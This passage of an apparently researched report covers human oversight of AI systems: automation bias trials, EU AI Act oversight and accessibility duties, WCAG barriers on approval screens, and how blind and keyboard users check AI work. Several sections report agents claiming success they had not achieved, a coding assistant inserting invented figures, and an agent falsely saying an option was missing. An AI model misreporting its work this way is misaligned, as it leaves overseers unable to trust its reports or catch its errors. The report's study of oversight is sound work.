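The order can influence the AI as well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The physician and the AI were each supposed to analyse the case independently before the AI compared their conclusions. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis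 first scored 8.9 points higher than those who went first.

In a sample of cases where the AI went first, its list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time. When the physician went first and the AI could see their answers, the figure was 48%, so the supposedly independent second opinion was partly a copy of the first. To keep the two separate, the software would have to hide the physician's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the physician. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so their trial is better evidence about the quality of diagnoses than about whether physicians catch the AI's mistakes.

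### Warnings from other models

Another option is to warn people which advice to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. An earlier trial by the same group had shown that bad advice could still mislead doctors after training.

That earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. The errors lowered the average diagnostic reasoning score by 14 points after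 statistical adjustment. If they affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points.

Automation bias accounts for only part of this loss. Physicians with flawed recommendations also received no good advice on three cases, and the trial had no group working without AI to show how much that advice helped.

In the 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a *nudge*, a cue meant to steer people's attention without restricting what they can do. The nudge included ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

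Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging randomised result for such a warning, but the score combines cases with and without errors, so physicians might have rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice, or both. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so the traffic light may not account for the whole gain.

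The traffic light probably works less well on natural errors than on planted ones. The researchers put the planted errors into ChatGPT's advice themselves, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. Models are more likely to share each other's natural errors. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's right and wrong answers was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and models. A panel of models could give a green light to an error they would all have made, and an overseer who trusted the light would have less reason to look for it.

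## What oversight law and accessibility rules require

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems classed as *high-risk*, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Most of the agents in the experiments described so far, which looked up ticket prices or wrote short programs, would probably not be in this class. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's account of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer.

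The Act also requires high-risk systems to meet accessibility rules, though people who have studied this duty disagree about which systems it covers.

### What overseers must be able to do

Under the Act, a *provider* is a company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

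- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*.

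Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, and it requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias but not to resist it. Awareness may not protect them much, since flawed recommendations misled even the AI-trained physicians in the 2025 trial in Pakistan.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation matters because two people who have both seen the AI's answer may make the same mistake.

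### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14 or of the accessibility duty.

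Some systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a provider sells the first unit of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after the deadline without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

Providers and deployers already have a related duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the 2026 regulation clarified that they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

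### Do the accessibility rules reach a professional console?

Article 16(l) requires providers to ensure that a high-risk system "complies with accessibility requirements in accordance with" two directives, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*. Directive 2016/2102, the Web Accessibility Directive, covers the websites and mobile apps of public-sector bodies. Directive 2019/882, the European Accessibility Act, covers a list of consumer products and services, such as computers, cash machines, e-readers, banking and online shopping.

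It is unclear whether Article 16(l) requires accessibility for a console that a private bank's employees use to review an AI system's loan decisions. Such a console is not a public-sector website, and customers never see it.

The words "in accordance with" may limit the AI Act's accessibility requirement to high-risk systems that the two EU accessibility directives already cover. *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019) defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade, business or profession, which excludes bank employees at work. Its preamble adds that its requirements are not binding on products and services outside its scope. A provider whose console falls outside both directives could therefore argue that no accessibility requirements apply to it. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, also interprets the requirements as applying where a high-risk system already falls within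 the scope of EU accessibility law.

Article 16(l) arguably covers the console because it applies to providers of high-risk systems in general. On this reading, those providers must meet the directives' technical requirements even if the directives themselves would not apply to them. The Act's preamble supports this reading. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 80*, providers should follow universal design principles so that AI is accessible to anyone who uses it or may be affected by it, which includes overseers. The preamble to Directive 2019/882 also encourages using that directive's requirements to meet accessibility duties in other EU laws. Noori's *AI Act Implementation Toolkit* (2025), a guide for disability organisations, treats the duty as covering all high-risk AI.

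Under the narrow reading, the duty would also add little to existing law. Many high-risk systems are tools for professionals, which it would not cover, and the consumer products and public websites it would cover must already be accessible. Defenders of the narrow reading could answer that the duty still exposes providers of those products to fines under the AI Act, and that a preamble can help interpret an article but cannot create a duty the article lacks.

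The history of the law slightly favours the broad reading. The Commission's original proposal contained only voluntary commitments on accessibility. The European Disability Forum's *Ensure horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for all Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems* (2022) objected to this. It noted that Directive 2019/882 covered only a limited range of products and asked legislators to refer to the directive's requirements in the AI Act. The final Act does refer to them, but this doesn't prove that the legislators wanted everything the campaigners wanted.

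The broad reading seems somewhat stronger because it gives the duty a purpose for most of the systems it names, but a court could reasonably choose either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans further guidelines on provider and deployer obligations, but these may not settle the question because the list of articles on which it must issue guidance includes Article 14 but not Article 16.

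The assessment that providers must complete before selling a high-risk system may also fail to reveal an inaccessible console. It covers the requirements in the section of the Act that contains Article 14, but the accessibility duty is in the next section. A provider could therefore complete the assessment without anyone trying to operate the console with only a keyboard.

### Other reasons a console may have to be accessible

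Public authorities' accessibility duties depend less on Article 16(l). Directive 2016/2102 exempts intranets only if they date from before 23 September 2019 and have not been substantially revised since. It therefore probably covers a new web-based console for benefits officers, though not a desktop program. EU procurement law also generally requires public bodies to consider accessibility when specifying things their staff will use.

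Another argument rests on Article 14 itself, which requires that the people assigned to oversight can interpret the system and stop it. An overseer who cannot use a mouse cannot stop the system if the stop button doesn't respond to a keyboard. A provider might reply that the deployer could assign someone else, and that Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". But a deployer that routinely reassigned the work in such cases could face a complaint under employment law.

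Directive 2000/78/EC requires employers to make *reasonable accommodation* for disabled employees. Employers must take appropriate measures, where a particular person needs them, to help that person get a job, do it and advance in it, unless the measures would be a disproportionate burden. A bank might have to provide a screen reader, change how an employee receives cases, or ask the console's provider to repair a button. This duty applies whichever reading of Article 16(l) is correct.

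But accommodation does not replace accessible design. The duty to accommodate falls on the employer, which may be unable to change software it has bought, and it usually takes effect only once a particular employee needs help. The accessibility directives instead require barriers to be absent before anyone complains. Under Directive 2019/882, making a product accessible does not remove the need to accommodate someone who still can't use it.

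### An approval screen under the technical rules

The most widely used technical rules for accessibility are the *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines* (WCAG), from the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body. Their testable criteria have three levels, A, AA and AAA, and laws usually require the first two.

Suppose an agent asks permission to pay an invoice for €4,800. The approval screen shows the invoice in a small viewer and puts a red border around the bank account number, because it differs from the one on the supplier's last invoice. The overseer has 30 seconds to approve or reject the payment. In the table, *focus* means the place on the screen where the next key press will take effect.

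| WCAG criterion | What it requires | How the approval screen could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | People can do everything with a keyboard | The invoice opens only with a mouse click |
| No keyboard trap | People can leave any part of the screen that they can reach by keyboard | The Tab key enters the invoice viewer and can't get out |
| Timing adjustable | People can turn off, adjust or extend most time limits | The request expires after 30 seconds, whatever the overseer does |
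| Focus order | Focus moves in an order that makes sense | "Reject" opens a box asking for a reason, but focus stays on the page behind it |
| Focus visible | People can see where the focus is | The overseer can't tell whether Enter will approve or reject |
| Use of colour | Colour is never the only visual sign of something | Only the red border indicates that the account number has changed |
| Status messages | Screen readers can announce updates without the user moving to them | "Payment stopped" appears on the screen, but the screen reader is silent |

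Several of these failures would directly affect oversight. An overseer who can't open an invoice can't notice errors in it, and one who can't see which button has focus might approve a payment while trying to reject it. Even a small gap in accessibility can matter. The European Commission's *Accessibility Statement* for its AI Act website says that people can navigate "most of the website" with a keyboard. That may be tolerable for reading about the law, but it would not be for an approval screen if keyboard users couldn't reach the reject button.

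The timing rule is more flexible than it sounds. One way to comply is to let people set the limit to at least ten times its default length, which here would be five minutes. Another is to warn them before time runs out and give them at least 20 seconds to ask for more with a simple action, such as pressing the space bar. They must be able to do this at least ten times. There are exceptions for real-time events and for limits that are essential to the activity. An agent trading shares might qualify, but an ordinary invoice can usually wait. (Longer limits also change what response times mean, which matters for anyone who analyses the logs.)

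The criterion does not specify what must happen when time runs out, so a screen that automatically approved the payment could satisfy it if overseers could extend the limit. Rejecting or pausing the payment would be much safer, but that choice is a matter of oversight design rather than accessibility.

The European standard EN 301 549 turns WCAG into requirements that buyers and regulators can use. Version 3.2.1 (2021) incorporates levels A and AA of WCAG 2.1 and applies most of the same criteria to desktop software. It also adds requirements for hardware and for working with assistive technology. Noori explains that providers can use EN 301 549 to demonstrate compliance with Article 16(l), and Hogan Lovells recommends testing against it because regulators are likely to use established benchmarks.

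Directive 2019/882 also has broader criteria for features that its detailed requirements don't address. These criteria, listed in an annex, include use without vision, without perception of colour, with limited manipulation or strength, and with limited cognition. The criterion on limited cognition is relevant to agents' long traces, because an overseer might be able to reach every line of a trace with a keyboard and still be unable to follow it.

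In the United States, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act applies to technology that federal agencies develop, buy, maintain or use. Agencies must give disabled employees access to information comparable to what their colleagues have, unless this would be an undue burden. It is therefore much clearer than in the EU whether professional tools are covered, although the law does not cover a private company's internal console. The current Section 508 standards are based on WCAG 2.0, which is older than the version in EN 301 549 and has no criterion on status messages. A console could meet the WCAG part of the Section 508 standards even if a screen reader never announced that the agent had stopped.

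### Checklists and empirical tests

Specialists can inspect a screen against the WCAG criteria, but no similar procedure exists for deciding whether people oversee a system effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two possible approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a position paper that reports no experiment.

One approach is for an auditor to use a checklist, which might confirm that the system has a stop button and that overseers have been adequately trained and warned about their tendency to trust AI too much. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it can establish that the parts of oversight exist without showing that they work. It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete, because an auditor could always add more items, such as the overseers' skills or the maximum length of a shift.

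The other approach is to test the overseers. Researchers could have them monitor a system for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override wrong decisions accurately. They could also compare interfaces. The tests measure whether oversight works, but they require people who know how to run them, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues also ask how often an organisation would have to repeat the test, for example after every software update or change of staff.

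The Duolingo work described earlier shows how much the results of the two approaches can differ. Noori lists monitoring exams for cheating among the high-risk uses of AI. Duolingo's proctors had written guidelines, a recording to watch and the power to reject the AI's flags, so they might well have passed a simple checklist. Yet they upheld half of the fake flags in the company's first experiment.

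Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but it would miss organisations whose checklist results are clear but whose overseers still fail. It might be better to base the amount of testing on the harm a missed error could do. An organisation could give every team a short test with planted errors and keep larger studies for systems where mistakes are most serious.

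A test needs a pass mark, and the law doesn't provide one. A miss rate that is acceptable for sorting job applications into folders might be unacceptable for a medical device. An organisation would also need a limit on false alarms. Some outputs have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy at the same time.

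Without concrete standards, they warn, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and organisations could decide afterwards that whatever they had done was the best available option. Standards bodies are working on this, but their delays were one reason the EU postponed the duties.

A poor test result also wouldn't show by itself who was responsible, because the provider must make effective oversight possible and the deployer must choose and support suitable people. If nobody catches an error when given plenty of time, the interface may not show the evidence clearly, which would suggest that the provider is responsible. The deployer's staffing is a more likely cause if people catch the error in a quiet room but miss it during a busy shift.

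### Passing an audit and passing a detection test

A console can pass an accessibility audit, which checks whether people can perceive and operate the interface, and still fail a detection test, which checks whether the people who took it noticed errors. The reverse can also happen.

Suppose the approval screen displays a green tick and the words "Account verified", but the agent has checked the wrong account. The message could pass the audit because it doesn't rely on colour and a screen reader can announce it, but it would falsely reassure every overseer. Perfect text labels would not have corrected the wrong check marks in the last Magentic-UI study.

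Now suppose the invoice opens only with a mouse click, which an audit would identify as a failure. A company tests 100 overseers with an invoice whose account number is wrong. Ninety-five use a mouse and catch the error 90% of the time on average. The other five use only a keyboard, can't open the invoice and never catch the error. The overall detection rate is 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%. If the pass mark were 85%, the console would pass even though five of the overseers could not do the task. If the company had recruited only mouse users, the rate would have been 90% and the test would not have revealed the problem.

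Repairing the invoice link would remove that barrier, but the company still wouldn't know whether keyboard users also catch 90% of the errors. They might have to press Tab 40 times to reach the invoice, or struggle to compare two account numbers that a sighted colleague sees side by side. To find out, the company would have to repeat the detection test with people who normally work by keyboard and report their results separately. Testing only five such people would give a rough estimate, but if all five missed the same error, the company would have good reason to re-examine the screen.

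## How people using keyboards and screen readers check AI work

The invoice that opens only with a mouse click is invented, but users of AI coding tools report similar barriers. Haque and Csallner (2026), in *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, collected such reports from the public issue trackers and forums of GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and OpenCode. They searched for terms such as "screen reader" and "contrast", had three language models classify the 2,652 results, and kept the 600 that all three models judged to be about visual accessibility. A manual check of 50 of these confirmed 47.

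### Following one approval request

Suppose a coding agent has changed a program and asks permission to run a command that will update a database. A sighted overseer sees a box appear with the command, the changed code and two buttons. A screen reader reads out one thing at a time, so someone who relies on it has to find out that the box has appeared, move to it, and listen to its parts.

Screen reader users can have trouble telling when an AI tool needs their permission or has finished responding. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, studied 16 programmers who used screen readers with GitHub Copilot. When Copilot needed permission, it announced "Action required: Run command in terminal", but then kept announcing "Progress", as it did while working. One participant asked, "Do I need to execute the command now? What exactly is the command?" Some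 tools announce too little. Haque and Csallner quote a user of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, who could not tell when a terminal agent had finished responding and periodically copied the terminal's text into another program to hear what had changed.

Some reports described dialogs that lost keyboard focus before users could reach the permission controls. The next key press then goes somewhere else. One of the Copilot participants accidentally moved focus out of the chat box and typed their message into an open file. Other reports described buttons that appeared only when the mouse pointer was over them. These buttons also cause problems for people who control a computer by voice, because they can't name a button they don't know about.

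Terminal agents often redraw the screen as they work, which made some screen readers freeze or skip lines. If a skipped line names the database the agent will act on, the overseer may hear a request that sounds complete. Copilot's "accessible view" presents its responses as plain text. Many participants liked it, but one found that it gave the changed code without naming the files. People with low vision have different problems. Some reports described approval dialogs with too little contrast to read, and enlarging the whole application could push controls out of sight.

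Programmers review changes in a *diff*, which shows removed and added lines together, usually in different colours. One colour-blind developer said that telling the two apart was their main difficulty. Someone who confuses them could approve the removal of a safety check, thinking the agent had added it. A screen-reader user hears the unchanged, removed and added lines one after another and has to remember which was which. One Copilot participant wanted a key that switched between the old and new versions. Another lost count of the changes they had left to review.

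In Copilot's chat panel, Ctrl+Enter accepted a code change. In the editor, the same keys opened a list of suggestions, so a person who had lost track of the focus could not predict what the keys would do. Another report described a user who could read a block of code in the accessible view but had to close the view and find the block again to insert it. An overseer who has to do this might approve one block and insert another.

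### What bug reports leave out

A bug report is good evidence that somebody met a barrier, but the number of reports doesn't measure how common the barrier is. Many people who can't use a tool probably abandon it without telling anyone, while one determined tester can file dozens of reports. The five most active reporters wrote 44% of the Copilot reports, compared with 7% to 14% for each of the other tools. Screen-reader problems made up 92% of the Copilot reports that Haque and Csallner could assign to a topic, while colour and contrast problems were the largest group for Claude Code. This difference could reflect who reports problems as well as how the tools work.

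The reports also don't show how many errors the barriers cause. Someone who can't reach the permission controls might approve the wrong action, but they might also ask a colleague or stop using the agent. One user of the NVDA screen reader preferred Cursor's AI but used Copilot because it was more accessible. That person would miss no errors in Cursor because they weren't using it.

The records also don't show whether developers removed a barrier. About 87% of the Claude Code reports were closed, mostly by automated accounts, and only 11% of the closed reports carried the label "completed". Haque and Csallner warn that even this label doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem.

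### Reviewing code by ear

Chen and colleagues gave each participant about an hour to extend a chat program, analyse some data or repair a calculator with Copilot's help. In this task, participants spent an average of 11.7 of their 38.3 minutes of programming work reviewing Copilot's responses, more than on any other activity. They then used Copilot in their own work for two weeks.

The researchers saw participants miss several errors, though they did not plant errors or calculate a detection rate. In one case, Copilot's message indicated success while the terminal showed a failure. The participant looked at the terminal only after the interviewer mentioned it. Two other participants asked Copilot to copy results from the terminal into a report, and it inserted made-up figures. They too learned of this from the interviewer, then had to switch repeatedly between windows to compare the numbers.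 "How can we verify it? It can lie," one said.

Participants could check the terminal in these cases, but most preferred not to use the built-in one, partly because they feared that keyboard focus would get stuck there. Checking took effort that a sighted colleague with both windows in view would hardly notice.

When AI output is hard to review, people may also check it only after accepting it. One participant had found responses from Cline, another coding assistant, so awkward to review that they often accepted them automatically, then read the files and tested the code. They admitted that this made it harder to notice what had changed. A log of approvals would make this person look careless, although they did check afterwards.

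Six of the 16 participants asked Copilot to assess its own work, for example by checking whether its tests covered everything they should. This saves the user a lot of listening, but if Copilot misinterpreted a requirement, it may well repeat the error when it checks. After two weeks, 12 of the 15 follow-up participants often used the mode in which Copilot answers questions without changing files directly, and 10 often used the mode in which it acts on its own. The mode in which it acts on its own had been the most popular during the set task, and Chen and colleagues attribute the change to a growing desire for control.

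### How blind people verify AI answers

People who can't see a photograph or a printed page have to check an AI system's account of it in some other way. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 people, 25 of them totally blind, who regularly used apps that read documents aloud or describe photos. Participants had four main ways of checking:

- They tried the apps in familiar, low-risk situations to learn where they fail. One knew that a description of a bar was wrong because it listed brands the bar didn't sell.
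- They used touch and hearing. An app identified a package as ice pops or ice cream bars, but its owner could feel that it was corn on the cob.
- They asked sighted people, especially when a mistake would be serious.
- They compared the answer with another app, device or source. One person asked an app to read the extension number on their office phone, then called it and reached the school counsellor.

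These checks work best when the person already has some idea of the right answer. An app read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of 1 October when the date was 10 January, and nothing about the sentence sounded wrong. Omissions can be just as hard to notice. The same app read out the text beside a checkbox without mentioning the box.

Comparing two apps has limits too. When one described an object as a clock and the other as a hat, the user knew that at least one was wrong but not which. Two apps can also agree and both be wrong, since AI models often make the same mistakes.

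Participants disagreed about whether apps should display a confidence rating. One said that if the rating were low, they would find a person to read the document instead. Another doubted that an app could calculate a meaningful rating without the original text to compare its reading with. Some wanted to challenge wrong answers. When an app described one participant's white cane as a hiking pole, the participant asked whether it was a cane, and the app repeated its mistake.

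Interviews can't establish a detection rate because people can describe only the errors they eventually discovered. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment in which blind and low-vision people used a prototype app to identify packaged food and noticed only half of its mistakes, even after repeated attempts. Similar shapes and sizes may have made the products hard to distinguish. One of Alharbi's participants could tell beans from corn by shaking the can, but few AI outputs allow a physical check like this.

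Checking also takes time. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed 14 blind people who used AI tools and online forums to solve computer problems. The AI's instructions could be fabricated or contradictory, and some depended on sight, such as "click the green button". The paper concludes from the interviews, without measuring it, that such unreliable answers give blind users more to check. It also cites measurements from a related task, in which screen-reader users took an average of 106 seconds to get through a set of search results and sighted people took about 36. A blind overseer who looks up an agent's claims online could face this delay for every claim.

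### When an agent reports that it has finished

Agents can make checking harder by reporting success when they have failed. In *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), four blind or low-vision people used a web agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 correctly. It failed 113, for example by adding an item to the basket as the cheapest without sorting by price. In the other 182, the request was incomplete or had several possible answers, and the agent did not ask what the user wanted.

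One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent chose one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours. Follow-up interviews showed that in 95% of such situations, participants had not realised they had a choice, although the paper does not give the number of situations. Like the estimated youth price in the aquarium task, the agent's choice was an assumption that an overseer might reject but has no reason to suspect.

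An agent can also wrongly report that something is impossible. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) collected 1,258 commands from eight blind people who used an agent on their own computers for three weeks. The agent fully carried out 52.5% of them. When asked to set custom margins in Microsoft Word, it wrongly replied that no such option existed. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that screen-reader users are often unsure whether something is missing or merely inaccessible. A false report that an option doesn't exist would fit their experience of badly designed software. *Are We There Yet?* can't show whether people believed such reports, because the researchers judged the outcomes themselves and did not record which failures the users noticed.

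Peng and colleagues built an agent called Morae that pauses when it finds a choice the user should make. It also plays a sound for each action and lets the user ask a second AI model to check the result. Ten blind or low-vision people rated their awareness of the results at 6.4 out of 7 with Morae, compared with 4.6 with OpenAI's Operator and 2.6 with the agent that Morae extends. These ratings measure how aware people felt, not whether they caught errors. In a separate test without users, Morae paused at the right moment in about 70% of the tasks that called for a pause, so a person who relied on it to pause for every choice would have missed some.

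### Errors people miss and evidence they cannot reach

Operator displayed its browser as a stream of pictures from a remote computer, so participants could not explore the page with their own screen readers and had to trust Operator's account of what it had done. If it had booked the wrong date, a blind overseer might have approved the booking because they could not check the page, as might a sighted overseer who was not paying attention.

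An *undetected error* is one that a person misses despite having a practical way to examine the evidence. An error is *unreachable* if the interface gives them no practical way to do so. A detection score counts both as misses, but better training or a clearer warning may reduce undetected errors and cannot reduce unreachable ones.

| Case | Could the person have checked? | What might help |
|---|---|---|
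| Copilot puts invented figures in a report | Yes, by switching to the terminal | Put the original figures beside the report |
| Operator displays a web page as pictures | Not with their own screen reader | Make the page's text available |
| An app gives a grill's buttons in the wrong order | Only partly: the user knew it was wrong but couldn't find the right order | Add labels that the user can read by touch |
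| An agent picks one of several equally cheap drinks | Yes, but they had no reason to look | Mention the other options |

The grill's owner had detected the error but couldn't correct it. They couldn't confirm the order with a second app because the buttons had symbols instead of words.

People can also miss something because they don't know to ask about it. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), sighted researchers followed scripts to play an AI that described 3D models to ten blind or low-vision people. Participants asked questions and built copies in clay. The descriptions gave them a general impression of the objects but not enough detail to specify changes, because a change could depend on a feature they had never heard about. The clay copies could reveal this problem even if every sentence in a description was accurate, because they showed what participants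 had understood without relying on how confident they felt.

A link to a source doesn't guarantee that readers can reach the evidence. In *Beyond Alternative Text*, Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer (2026) built a prototype that answers questions about scientific documents and identifies the records behind each answer. They acknowledge that blind readers may not find it practical to check an answer by opening a data file or returning to the original PDF. They have not yet tested the system with blind readers.

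Researchers could separate the two kinds of miss by asking participants, after they give their verdict, to go to the evidence using their usual equipment. The error was unreachable if they can't get there, and undetected if they get there and immediately see the problem. Some participants may reach the evidence but be unable to interpret it, for example because the screen reader reads a table as a string of numbers, and these cases should have their own category.

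Suppose screen-reader users judge 100 wrong outputs. They catch 45, miss 25 that they could have checked, and can't reach the evidence for the other 30. Their overall detection rate is 45%, but it is 64% for the 70 errors they could check. If mouse users also caught 64% of those 70 errors, the gap in overall detection would come from access, not from how well people judged the evidence they could reach. The overall rate still matters because all 55 undetected errors get through.

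### The missing comparison

Searches found no controlled experiment comparing how many AI errors people catch with and without a screen reader, though one may exist. No study in this section compares keyboard users with mouse users.

Before their study of programmers who use screen readers, Chen and colleagues had four sighted engineers try the tasks with Copilot, only to check that the tasks were hard enough. The engineers finished most of the work in 20 to 40 minutes, while only one of the 16 screen-reader users met every requirement in about an hour. These results can't be compared directly, because the engineers were professionals with at least five years' experience and many of the screen-reader users had little experience with Copilot's advanced features. The researchers also measured completed work, not detected errors.

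Comparing screen-reader users fairly with sighted users would be difficult because researchers can't randomly assign people to be experienced with a screen reader. Testing sighted volunteers with their monitors off would mostly show how hard a screen reader is for beginners. A more informative test would have regular screen-reader users check AI work with similar planted errors in two versions of an interface, one with a known barrier and one without it. If they caught more errors without the barrier, that would be evidence that it makes errors harder to catch.

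People who can see the screen but can't use a mouse need a separate test. Someone with a hand tremor may read a diff at a glance but struggle to reach the reject button, so results from blind participants would be a poor guide to how well this group performs. There is even less evidence about these users. Haque and Csallner, for example, told their language models to exclude keyboard problems unrelated to vision or screen readers.

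## Comparing times and logs across input methods

Two overseers can read an AI output equally carefully and reach the same verdict, yet leave very different records because one uses a mouse and the other a keyboard. A company that compares their times or logs could wrongly conclude that one was less careful.

### Where a five-second rule fails

The *keystroke-level model* estimates how long a routine computer task takes by adding up standard times for small actions. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) gives 1.1 seconds for pointing with a mouse, 0.2 seconds for a click and 0.28 seconds for a key press. Once a mouse user has decided to approve an agent's request, pointing and clicking takes about 1.3 seconds. If the approve button is 25 tab stops away, a keyboard user needs about 7.3 seconds (26 × 0.28) to press Tab 25 times and then Enter.

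Suppose a company treats any approval in under five seconds as careless. A mouse user who reads a short request for three seconds and approves it takes 4.3 seconds and is flagged. A keyboard user who approves it without reading takes 7.3 seconds and passes. If a screen reader spent one second announcing each control, reaching the button and approving would take about 32 seconds. Raising the threshold to 12 seconds would catch the careless keyboard user, but mouse users would then have to read for 10.7 seconds and keyboard users for only 4.7.

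A keyboard shortcut would reverse the difference. Pressing two keys takes 0.56 seconds, less than half as long as pointing and clicking.

The model can show that a rule is unfair, but not what correction a particular person needs. Kieras gives a range of 0.12 to 1.2 seconds for a key press, depending on the typist, so the same 26 presses could take from 3 to 31 seconds. UBC Okanagan's *What About Keystrokes?* adds that the model assumes people make no mistakes.

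Recordings of real users also show a large gap. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday computer tasks. The sighted group averaged 92 seconds and 73 actions per task. The blind and low-vision group averaged 211 seconds and 179 key presses, about 72% of them Tab or arrow keys, and never used a mouse.

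No single multiplier would correct for time differences between input methods. In *WebinSitu*, Bigham, Cavender and colleagues (2007) logged the web browsing of ten blind and ten sighted people for a week. The blind participants took 4.5 times as long as the sighted participants to choose a search result, but only 1.5 times as long to comment on a page they had visited.

### Signals that vanish or change meaning

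Many measures of attention assume that people point at things and look at them.

| Signal | What it may mean with a mouse | What happens without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | The person is considering an item | It disappears, or occurs as the person passes the item |
| Cursor path | The person is searching or hesitating | It disappears |
| Scrolling | The person is moving through the text | The page may scroll by itself to follow a screen reader |
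| Gaze | The person has or hasn't looked at something | It still works for sighted keyboard users but not for blind people |
| Pause | The person is reading, thinking or absent | The person may be listening |
| Key presses | The person is writing | The person may be reading or moving around |

Pauses and repeated actions are easy to misread. The blind and low-vision participants in the study by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues often waited for the screen reader to finish before continuing. They also repeated actions to check that they had worked, which an analyst might mistake for confusion.

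Some measures could even have the opposite meaning for screen-reader users. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed silent errors spent more of their time not typing. But screen-reader users press keys to move through text, so the same measure would count much of their reading as typing.

Hover and focus events can suggest interest that a user doesn't have. Amjad, Jah and Gulzar (2026), in *Unintended Privacy Risks of Using Assistive Technology on Web Applications*, simulated how screen-reader users move through news websites. Moving the pointer or keyboard focus over 67,137 advertisements triggered 345,498 requests to tracking companies, about five per advertisement. A sighted reader can look past an advertisement without triggering them. Similarly, an overseer who passes a link to evidence on the way to the approve button might seem to have considered that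 evidence.

A focus log can also fail to record reading. The Accessibility Developer Guide's *Browse and focus modes* explains that a screen reader has its own cursor, separate from the browser's focus, though the two often move together. A person could listen to a whole invoice while the log shows the focus on a button elsewhere.

### What assistive technology does to an event log

Websites track what users do through *events*, messages the browser sends when someone clicks or presses a key. A screen reader can intercept a key press before it becomes an event. In a discussion in WebAIM's *E-mail List Archives*, an accessibility specialist explains that in the reading mode of the NVDA screen reader, pressing H moves to the next heading without sending the key press to the website. Pressing Enter on a button sends the website a simulated mouse click, so the log may show a mouse click when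 the user pressed a key.

Logs also vary between operating systems. The developer blog dakahn reports that Windows screen readers normally send only a click when someone presses a button, while those on macOS send both a click and a key press. But a Mac user who commented on the test page in Roselli's *Brief Note on Buttons, Enter, and Space* (2022) found that VoiceOver raised the count of button presses but not the count for any key. The accounts probably differ because this person used VoiceOver's own key command. To compare key counts, researchers would therefore have to test each combination of equipment and command.

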